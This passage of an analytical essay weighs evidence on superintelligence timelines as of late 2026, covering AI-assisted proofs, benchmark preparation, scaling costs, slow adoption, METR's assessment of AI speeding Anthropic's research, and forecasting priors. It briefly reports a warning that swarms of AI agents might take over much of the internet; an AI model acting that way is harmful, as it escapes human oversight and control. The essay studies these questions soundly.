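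The AI's own share of the work is less clear. Alpöge directed Claude toward a promising approach over about six weeks. In the Navier–Stokes case, The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) describes OpenAI's dispute with Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had spent nearly a year on closely related problems using OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but concedes that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products may have helped improve its models.

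Even if humans supplied important ideas, these proofs refute the argument from accumulating errors. LeCun's formula assumes that errors are never corrected, but when Lean rejects a step, the model can try another. Marcus can claim some credit, because a neural network that proposes steps to a symbolic checker is close to the hybrid he has long recommended.

Most work has no such checker. A legal strategy or a company's plan can be wrong for years before anyone finds out. Naam collected figures in which models succeed 80 percent of the time only on real tasks that take minutes, which suggests that reliability is still a problem in such work. The broad claim that language models cannot reason through unfamiliar problems has failed, but narrower doubts remain about their reliability without a checker and their ability to learn on the job. A model that did one messy job for a year and steadily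 improved from experience, without retraining, would be strong evidence against both doubts.

### Performance and competence

Rodney Brooks argued in "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions" (*MIT Technology Review*, 2017) that people were confusing performance with competence, because they judged programs by a rule of thumb that works only for humans. When a person tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can safely assume that they know roughly how far people can throw a Frisbee and whether anyone can eat one. A captioning program of the time could produce the same sentence but couldn't answer either question.

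The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described four fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). One is treating success on a narrow task as a step toward general intelligence. She cited Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. The others are assuming that what people find easy will be easy for machines, being misled by words such as "learn" and "understand" when applied to programs, and thinking that intelligence needs a brain but not a body.

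Brooks's example is out of date, since an ordinary chatbot in 2026 can caption the photograph and answer the follow-up questions. In 2017 each impressive result usually came from a separate program, so skill at one task did not imply skill at another. Deep Blue, for example, could play chess but could not write an essay. Now a single model can write software, play unfamiliar games and work on open problems in mathematics. The monkey comparison fits such a model poorly because its abilities have spread well beyond the task it first succeeded at.

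A model that solves a very hard problem can still do badly at tasks people find easy. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with proving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory. The same model scored 7.8 percent on puzzle games that, according to Alberto, people reliably play at above 90 percent, although better memory and a newer model closed most of the gap within months.

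Scores can also reflect preparation. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, testers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a hand-crafted program to help it with one known game. It scored 97.1 percent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one with the same help. Claude Opus 5 needed no such program in July, but Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics, stating the hidden rules before its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that genre of puzzle, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

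A recent opinion piece in ITWeb takes the objection further and asks whether the intelligence belongs to the model or to the whole system of data centers, software, training data and people who correct mistakes. The distinction matters for forecasts mainly when the system includes people. If a model, a proof checker and a data center can together outperform every mathematician, it makes little practical difference which of them is intelligent. But a system that works only because skilled people correct its errors is a long way from superintelligence.

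This is a good argument against using benchmark trends to predict when superintelligence will arrive, but a weak argument that it is far off, because it shows only that some evidence for rapid progress is worse than it looks. It would be hard to use this argument to dismiss high scores by one model across many unrelated tests whose designers had kept both the questions and the format private, or whole jobs done well by a model that nobody had specially prepared for them.

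### Will the inputs run short?

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI progress has depended on spending that grows much faster than the results. In "The Scaling Paradox" (2025), he writes that a language model's error is roughly proportional to the computation used to train it raised to the power of −0.05. Cutting the error by 10 percent therefore takes about eight times as much computation, and halving it takes about a million times as much (2²⁰).

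That alone doesn't prove progress will slow, because a small drop in prediction error can bring a large gain in useful ability. Ord's later essays make a stronger case, based on the two methods companies have relied on since 2024. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The other is letting the model reason for longer before it answers. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in reasoning.

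Reinforcement learning was also cheap at first only because companies did so little of it. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a model's basic training and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Spending ten times as much on reinforcement learning adds 9 percent to the total bill. Another tenfold increase brings the bill to $200 million, and a third brings it to $1.1 billion. With longer reasoning, the customer or the company pays again every time the model uses it. Ord wrote in a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

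Epoch AI has given the most detailed case that the inputs will last for some years. Its 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined electricity, chip production, training data and the delays in moving data between chips. Electricity looked like the tightest limit, but Epoch concluded that by 2030 companies could probably train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. It expected that images, video and text generated by AI could supplement human writing, but was much less sure how useful they would be. The report came before Ord's essays and doesn't address his point about diminishing returns, because it covers how much computation will be available, not what that computation will achieve.

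Other work by Epoch comes closer to a reply. In 2024 Epoch estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of language modeling about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress has the same effect as eight times as much computation, which by Ord's formula is enough to reduce the error by 10 percent. In 2025 Epoch found that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests had been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test. A result that is absurdly expensive when a model first achieves it may therefore become affordable soon afterwards.

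Results from 2026 are mixed on whether the cost of computing will limit progress. For the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI ran up to 10,000 agents at once for about 88 hours and spent millions of dollars on computing, more than the prize is worth. But on ARC-AGI-3, more reasoning per move lowered the total cost. Under the standard set-up, Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium effort for $48,090. At maximum effort it scored 62.7 percent for $26,098, because it finished the games in fewer actions. METR's November estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months also shows no sign yet of the slowdown Ord expects.

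Money will eventually set a limit. In 2024 Epoch and its co-authors found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had been growing 2.4 times a year. Starting from GPT-4's reported $100 million in 2023, that rate gives about $46 billion in 2030, which the largest technology companies could afford. By 2033 the cost would be more than $600 billion, and by 2035 $3.6 trillion, which no company could pay unless AI had already transformed the economy. If superintelligence needs much more computation than firms can buy by the early 2030s, it may not arrive until algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. Ord's argument therefore explains why progress might slow in the 2030s much better than it explains why superintelligence can't arrive before then. The argument would look wrong if spending on computation leveled off for two or three years while AI's abilities kept improving at the present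 rate.

### Slow institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They describe four stages: researchers invent new AI methods, developers build useful products, people and firms start using them, and organizations, more slowly, rearrange their work to benefit. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and retrained the workers, which took about forty years. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slower still, because users need evidence of safety that only experience can provide.

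Figures from 2026 mostly fit this account. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. In a US Census survey cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, the share would take nearly ten more years to reach 80 percent, though adoption often speeds up partway through.

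Software should be one of the easiest industries for AI to change. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads. If a release takes 100 hours, including 36 of coding, and AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the total falls to about 77 hours and the team can release 30 percent more. The researchers did not measure hours this way, but the example shows how a large gain in coding speed can lead to a much smaller gain in releases when people still have to design, test and approve the product.

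AI adoption can be slow by most measures and still very fast by historical standards. AI companies' revenue grew far faster than forecasters expected, and people can use a chatbot without a new factory or wiring. Capable AI might also do some of the reorganizing that adoption requires. These points weaken the comparison with electricity, but regulators, managers and customers would still have to agree to the changes.

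Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will be slow, that delay comes after the invention. If a laboratory built a superintelligence next year and hospitals took thirty years to use it, only its benefits in hospitals would be delayed. Some of its dangers might come sooner, since a system that could break into computer networks could do so before hospitals adopted it.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt superintelligence for separate reasons. They think people equipped with good tools, including AI, can already do far more than unaided humans, which leaves few tasks where AI could pull far ahead. They treat chess as an exception. Research mathematics may be becoming another, because Alpöge had both expert training and the best available tools, and still wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts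 hundreds of long-standing problems solved with AI since September. However, proofs are unusually easy to check, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence that AI could pull ahead in fields such as politics or business.

If national productivity growth rose sharply within two or three years of a major AI advance, especially if the rise extended to heavily regulated industries, that would count against the slow-adoption thesis. Another decade of small gains would support the thesis but would not show whether superintelligence existed.

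Slow adoption could delay superintelligence itself. Lower sales would leave companies less money for the next model, and if AI must learn some skills from real use, it cannot learn them where nobody uses it. Neither effect is likely to hold back AI research much while investors keep funding it, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research before releasing it.

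## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Forecasts for 2027 now depend mainly on how much AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In November, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, and within a week several forecasters had moved their dates much closer. Skeptics mostly accept that Anthropic has sped up, but they dispute how much of the speedup AI caused and whether it leads to superintelligence.

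### When would self-improvement sustain itself?

Good's intelligence explosion requires each gain in AI's research ability to speed up research more than the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. Suppose, in a simple model, that AI does all the research and works twice as fast whenever its ability doubles. Each doubling takes more work than the last because the easy ideas have gone. If the work grows by a factor *d* each time, every doubling takes *d*/2 times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

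| Doubling of ability | Months needed if *d* = 1.6 | Months needed if *d* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.6 | 15 |
| Third | 7.7 | 18.8 |
| Fifth | 4.9 | 29.3 |
| Tenth | 1.6 | 89.4 |
| All ten | 54 (4.5 years) | 399 (33 years) |

When *d* is 1.6, the intervals never add up to more than five years, however many there are, so in theory ability becomes infinite within five years. In practice, a shortage of chips or a physical limit would stop the process earlier. When *d* is 2.5, AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. The dividing line is 2, where doublings arrive at a steady pace.

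In real laboratories, people still do part of the research, and experiments need chips, whose supply doesn't grow when software improves. Both limits weaken the feedback from better AI to faster AI research. But companies keep adding chips and staff, so progress can stay fast for years even if the feedback alone would fade.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad doubts that the feedback is strong enough, mainly because good ideas get harder to find. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping chip density doubling on schedule came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This example is weaker than it sounds, because chip density doubled about 21 times over the period, so each doubling took only about 15 percent more researchers than the last. If doubling a chip's density also doubled research ability, *d* would be 1.15,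 well inside the explosive range.

But it plainly doesn't, and Thorstad has a better argument here. He points out that exponential growth in computing has brought only steady gains in chess strength and similar abilities. Suppose that one doubling of research ability takes ten doublings of chip density. The work then grows fourfold with each doubling of ability (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4), and self-improvement fades. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with either outcome, and the dispute is about how steep they are in AI research, for which nobody has a reliable value of *d*.

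### What METR found at Anthropic

The closest outside look at the question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews, and that METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and staff numbers, and records of how much code people wrote and how much the company spent on AI agents.

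METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

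The estimated speed-up of 1.9 depends on models that the public cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 in an earlier document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and thezvi points out that the newer internal models account for the increase.

The result also depends on choices in the analysis. According to Bot Mutiny, other choices give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's early scores understated its models at the time, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Ramez Naam adds that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which a company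 can do without anyone's research speeding up.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI now accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helps as an assistant and makes few contributions entirely on its own.

The evidence on how much AI speeds up its own development is poor. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same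 amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized a different Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that researchers' effective output must have more than doubled, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

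The redactions are a serious weakness because outsiders have to take the 80 percent figure largely on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its own staff disagreed about it. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster.

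METR found that a public risk report from Anthropic in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This gives some reason to think METR was not simply repeating what its host wanted to hear.

### How a doubling becomes a factor of 1.7, or of ten

Forecasters wanted to know how much of the speed-up AI had caused. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's revision of November 10, put AI's part at a factor of 1.7. Simple arithmetic gives about the same number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9. Eighty percent of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress 1.72 times as fast. Treating the causes as factors that multiply gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. With METR's outer figures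 of 1.3 and 3, the first method gives anything from 1.24 to 2.6. (The 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 document is a different quantity, because it covers the speed-up from all causes.)

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers themselves must have sped up far more than this. She now works at METR, but she took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report. Her reasoning has three steps:

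1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation. If each used to supply half, and computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total (1.5 + 0.5 = 2). Allowing for uncertainty, she uses two to three times.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labor and from computation for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of improvement is proportional to √(labor × experiments). Without extra experiments, labor has to rise by the square of 2 or 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
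3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, she thinks the necessary speed-up may be about ten times.

Cotra compares the result to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She notes that this fits the staff's figure of 12. If better AI speeds up researchers further, and they then build still better AI, the gains compound, and what she calls the naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

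The extrapolation requires *d* to stay below 2, and Cotra's third step shows why it might not. Some of AI's help already goes into offsetting harder problems, and METR's figure for one year doesn't show how quickly that burden grows. METR reported seeing neither strong diminishing returns nor a bottleneck likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it also said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and the analysis isn't public.

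### AI Futures' new dates

Lifland and colleagues mainly forecast the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is close to superintelligence. In August the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the superhuman researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The group estimates that AI's contribution is now about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

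Lifland and colleagues used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the exponential growth in speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
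| Use the researcher Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that better software alone can sustain an explosion | During 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of AI Futures' older model that match a 1.7-fold effect in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them start from Anthropic's figures. If staff exaggerate their productivity or the index overstates progress, that error will make several of the dates too early.

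The February date is the least convincing. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, the older model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues discarded the runs that didn't match and took the date from the rest, which treats an uncertain estimate as if it were known. If a report like METR's is ten times as likely to appear when the true speedup is at least 1.7-fold as when it is lower, a person who had trusted the 4 percent should raise it to about 29 percent, not 100. The forecasters say their model was wrong, though they have not worked out why. If so, its date for the next milestone also deserves less trust.

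When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the model's dates moved later. The dates also depend heavily on the choice of model. In February, according to METR's *Notes*, Kwa used a simplified version of the AI Futures model and projected that AI research would be 99 percent automated in about 2032.

### Is AI really the cause?

The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but changed his mind two weeks later. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people overlooked the computation that Anthropic uses for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models, but not in the computation researchers use to try out ideas.

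Tadepalli used a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to estimate that if Anthropic had twice as much computation for experiments as its past trend implied, progress would be 1.24 times as fast, even with the same amount of help from AI. He has no figures for what Anthropic actually used, but his reasoning is plausible because a company whose researchers become much more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they did not determine how much AI contributed.

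This possibility weakens Cotra's second step considerably. If labor and experiments together have to rise by a factor of 4 to 9, and experiments have doubled, labor only has to rise by a factor of 2 to 4.5. The difference also matters for the future, because chips have to be bought each time, while an idea that AI finds once can go into every later model.

Tadepalli also thinks the staff's estimates are far too high. In his first explainer, he had assumed that AI made each researcher seven times as fast. He now points out that if that were true, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models. The figure fits a rule under which making everyone *s* times as fast is worth as much as having *s*² times as many people, since extra people get in one another's way. Under that rule, a sevenfold speedup is worth having 49 times as many people, and losing 98 percent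 of the staff leaves about one person in 49.

When OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computation, to keep the newest AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By the same rule, accepting a 40 percent cut in staff implies a speed-up of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3. In Greenblatt's model, that makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

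But the two surveys measure different things. Anthropic's staff compared working with AI to working without it, while OpenAI's staff compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025 that could already write a lot of code. OpenAI's figure of 1.3 therefore leaves out everything AI had contributed by then. It is still useful here because METR was trying to explain an acceleration that began only two months before GPT-5.2 appeared. People also answer more carefully when they have to name something they would give up. Tadepalli suspects the true effect is larger than OpenAI's survey implies, but not much larger.

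Multiplying Tadepalli's two factors, 1.24 for experiments and 1.12 for AI's help, gives about 1.4. That is within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 and matches the figure for all developers' models, but it is below the 1.9 measured on Anthropic's own models and below the 1.5 at the bottom of that estimate's confidence interval. The two factors are enough if the true figure is near 1.4, but if Anthropic really is going twice as fast, then AI must be helping more than OpenAI's survey implies, experiments must have increased by a very large amount, or there must be some other cause.

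His other piece of evidence comes from Google DeepMind. Many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting it as a leading AI company because they assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models and would use them to stay ahead. Then two new Google models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, did very well on benchmarks, although Google's own figures on automated research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's picture of Anthropic. This counts against the idea that the first company to automate its research will pull far ahead of the others. It is weaker evidence about whether AI speeds up research in general, because AI might have helped all three companies while Google caught up by using more chips or having better ideas. Tadepalli also concedes that Google's unreleased models may still be behind.

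### Real work at OpenAI and Google

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam examines how AI performs on work that researchers at OpenAI and Google actually do. He uses data that OpenAI published in September and November and that Google published with its Gemini Argon model. On this work, he finds 80 percent time horizons of nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Index scores would predict roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the usual extrapolations imply.

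The same data look quite different at a lower success rate. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives OpenAI's figures for tasks that agents finished without human help:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 50 percent horizon was therefore roughly two or three hours in October, about ten times the 80 percent horizon. Success on the longest tasks had nearly tripled in seven months.

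Whether a 35 percent success rate speeds up research depends on how long it takes to check the result. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a six-hour task and does it personally if the agent fails. With half an hour of checking, the average time is 0.5 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.4 hours, making the work about 1.4 times as fast. At March's success rate of 13 percent, the agent would have saved almost no time. But if checking takes two hours, the average is 5.9 hours, and even October's agent is nearly useless. This less favorable case can't be rare, because according to TechRadar, apparently finished work often contained mistakes that took substantial human correction.

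Success also varied with the type of work. OpenAI's agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing software to run finished models for users. As with software releases, the work that AI does badly limits the overall gain. To make researchers ten times as fast, AI has to cut the time their work takes by 90 percent. A tenfold speed-up at OpenAI is very hard to reconcile with these figures.

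They don't refute METR's findings about Anthropic, which has published no comparable data. Naam reasonably criticizes the company for this, since it claims the largest effect. His comparison also covers only agents working alone, whereas Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assisting people.

### Tests of released models

METR's second November report, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models, so it doesn't rely on secret evidence. The work-week horizon and the 3.6-month doubling time come from this report. Its results confirm that progress is fast but give little sign that it has recently sped up.

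Lee lists METR's earlier 50 percent horizons: four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every three and a half months. Growth from 12 hours in February to 40 in November would be slower, at fewer than two doublings in nine months. The comparison is very rough, because METR changed its tasks and its figure for Opus 4.6 was so uncertain. Still, Naam reports that each doubling of the 80 percent horizon has come with a gain of about five index points. If the whole industry were now gaining index points twice as fast, horizons should double about every two months, and METR's figure implies much slower growth than that.

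Several explanations could reconcile the two November reports. The acceleration may be confined to Anthropic, or appear mainly in models it has not released. A doubling time fitted over a long period could also hide a change in the last few months. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, says the acceleration is visible only when one counts the unreleased models.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR also tested research ability more directly, using a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1 percent reduction cost about $2,500 in human work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already highly optimized version. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8,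 cut the time by about 1 and 1.5 percent respectively, while the same amount spent on human work would have been expected to cut it by roughly 4 percent. Two older models made no real progress.

METR summarizes each result as an expenditure horizon, the budget at which human work becomes the better value. The highest horizon was $3,300, so in mid-2026 agents working alone were worth using for small improvements but not for large ones. This supports what Anthropic's staff said, that AI was mainly an assistant. It doesn't settle the present dispute, because much better models have appeared since.

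### From automated research to superintelligence

Tadepalli's most important objection would hold even if METR were right about everything. A superhuman AI researcher only has to surpass people at AI research, which depends heavily on programming and on experiments with measurable results. Superintelligence also has to surpass the best people at diplomacy, running a company, treating patients and other work where data are scarcer and success is harder to judge. AI Futures' model treats reaching superintelligence as more of the same kind of research. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often accept that AI will automate its own research but doubt the step from there to superintelligence.

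METR's study provides no evidence on the step, since its main estimate concerns well-specified tasks. Lifland and colleagues could answer that a million tireless AI researchers would find ways to learn from less data, and they may be right. But some information can't be collected faster than events happen. Faster programmers wouldn't much shorten a five-year trial of a treatment, for example. The 35 to 65 percent range for 2027 therefore depends on an assumption that none of the November evidence tests.

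### What evidence would decide the dispute?

The most useful single measurement would be a repeat of METR's estimate in the spring or summer of 2027. If growth is compounding, the rate should be well above twice the old one by then. If it is still about twice the old one, AI may be speeding up research a lot without causing an explosion. If it has fallen, the fading case looks more likely. A higher rate would favor Cotra and AI Futures, provided that spending on chips had not risen even faster.

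That condition makes the amount of computation Anthropic uses for experiments the most important undisclosed figure. McCandlish promised on November 5 that the company would publish an analysis within weeks. If it shows that this computation grew at its old rate, Tadepalli loses his main alternative explanation. If it grew at twice that rate or more, METR's 80 percent is probably too high. An outside reviewer could publish the growth rate without revealing what the experiments were about.

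Companies could also replace opinion polls with trials. A team would randomly assign similar tasks to researchers using the newest model and researchers using one from a year earlier, then compare how long each group takes to produce work that passes review. These trials would miss the benefits of projects that nobody would attempt without AI, but they would show whether the speed-up is closer to 1.3 times or 10 times.

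OpenAI has proposed another measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text before any training on particular tasks. Companies therefore can't easily improve their scores by training for benchmarks. According to thezvi, in *AI #196*, OpenAI published how its models' perplexity has improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. If perplexity improved faster for the same amount of computation, that would be good evidence that algorithms are advancing more quickly.

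Naam's case would weaken if the 80 percent horizon on real research rose from minutes to hours during 2027. None of these measurements would test whether automated research leads to superintelligence. The best evidence for that step would be rapid gains in work that can't be checked quickly or automatically. If AI companies still depend on human researchers at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, all of AI Futures' forecasters will have been wrong about the milestone they considered likely.

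## How much should past failures count against today's forecasts?

Many people see no need to weigh the evidence behind forecasts such as AI Futures' 2027 dates. They point out that researchers have promised human-level machines since the 1950s, and that every promise whose date has passed was wrong.

Past failures don't prove that today's forecasts are wrong, because any technology that takes longer than expected collects failed predictions before it arrives. Simon's ten-year forecast for chess failed in 1967, but a computer beat the world champion in 1997. A more careful version of the argument, which prompted Muehlhauser's study, is only that today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. We can estimate, at least roughly, how much to correct for that optimism.

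### Extraordinary claims

The careful version gains force when the forecasters' record is combined with the size of what they predict. Williams calls the starting point "default scepticism". With the record added, the argument runs:

1. Superintelligence within a few years would be the largest and fastest change in human history.
2. Such changes almost never happen, so the probability before looking at any evidence is very low.
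3. Only very strong evidence can make a very improbable claim likely.
4. Much of the evidence that the public hears is the word of experts, and experts of this type have been wrong before.
5. So the probability should stay low.

Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* applied the same standard to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The article's example of good practice is how physicists planning the atomic bomb in 1942 handled the worry that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction would release energy faster than the air could lose it, and found that it would not.

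Bethe could do this because he had a theory of the reaction. No one has a theory of how much computation or how many new ideas AGI needs, so forecasters and skeptics cannot settle the question as he did and have to argue about probabilities.

### What is an unreliable announcement worth?

Bayes' rule shows how far an announcement should change someone's mind. It is easiest to use with odds, so that a 10 percent chance becomes 1 to 9:

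odds afterward = odds before × (chance of the announcement if AGI is near ÷ chance of it if AGI is far off)

Suppose a reader gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and leading experts then announce that it is near. If experts would say so 90 percent of the time when it is near and 80 percent of the time when it is far off, the announcement is 1.125 times as likely when AGI is near. The reader's odds should then rise from 1:9 to 1.125:9, a probability of about 11 percent. The table adds two other invented cases.

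| Experts announce it when near | Experts announce it when far off | Chance after an announcement | Chance if they stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 80% | 11% | 5% |
| 90% | 30% | 25% | 2% |

Even if an expert's announcement that success is near carries no information, the reader only returns to the original 10 percent. Going lower would make sense only if experts made such announcements less often when success was near than when it was far off, and nothing in the history suggests that they do. The record is therefore a good reason to give up any confidence gained from the experts' enthusiasm, but not to go below the probability one started with.

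Weighing today's forecasts also requires knowing how often experts would say AGI was close if it were. The track record can't show this because, as far as anyone can tell, experts made all the early announcements when AGI was far off. It shows only how often they raise false alarms.

Failed predictions that human-level AI was near were less common than people remember. In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, only 27 percent expected it within 20 years. If the share of researchers expecting it soon was typically closer to 30 percent than 80, a broad shift among them toward early dates deserves some weight. But futurists such as Kurzweil and Moravec kept predicting human-level machines for decades, so one more prediction from a committed futurist is much weaker evidence.

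### A prior from 70 years of failure

Researchers have been trying to build AGI for 70 years without success, which suggests that it is hard, regardless of what anyone predicted.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such cases. His example was someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen every day so far, and who wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. For AGI, count each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a trial. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of success. After 70 failures that is 1 in 72, so the chance of another failure is 71/72. Over ten years the chance of continued failure is

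71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 0.88

which leaves about a 12 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

The rule assumes that the chance of success is unknown but the same every year, and that before the first trial every value from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. This last assumption is absurd for AGI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that it implies a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance within the first ten.

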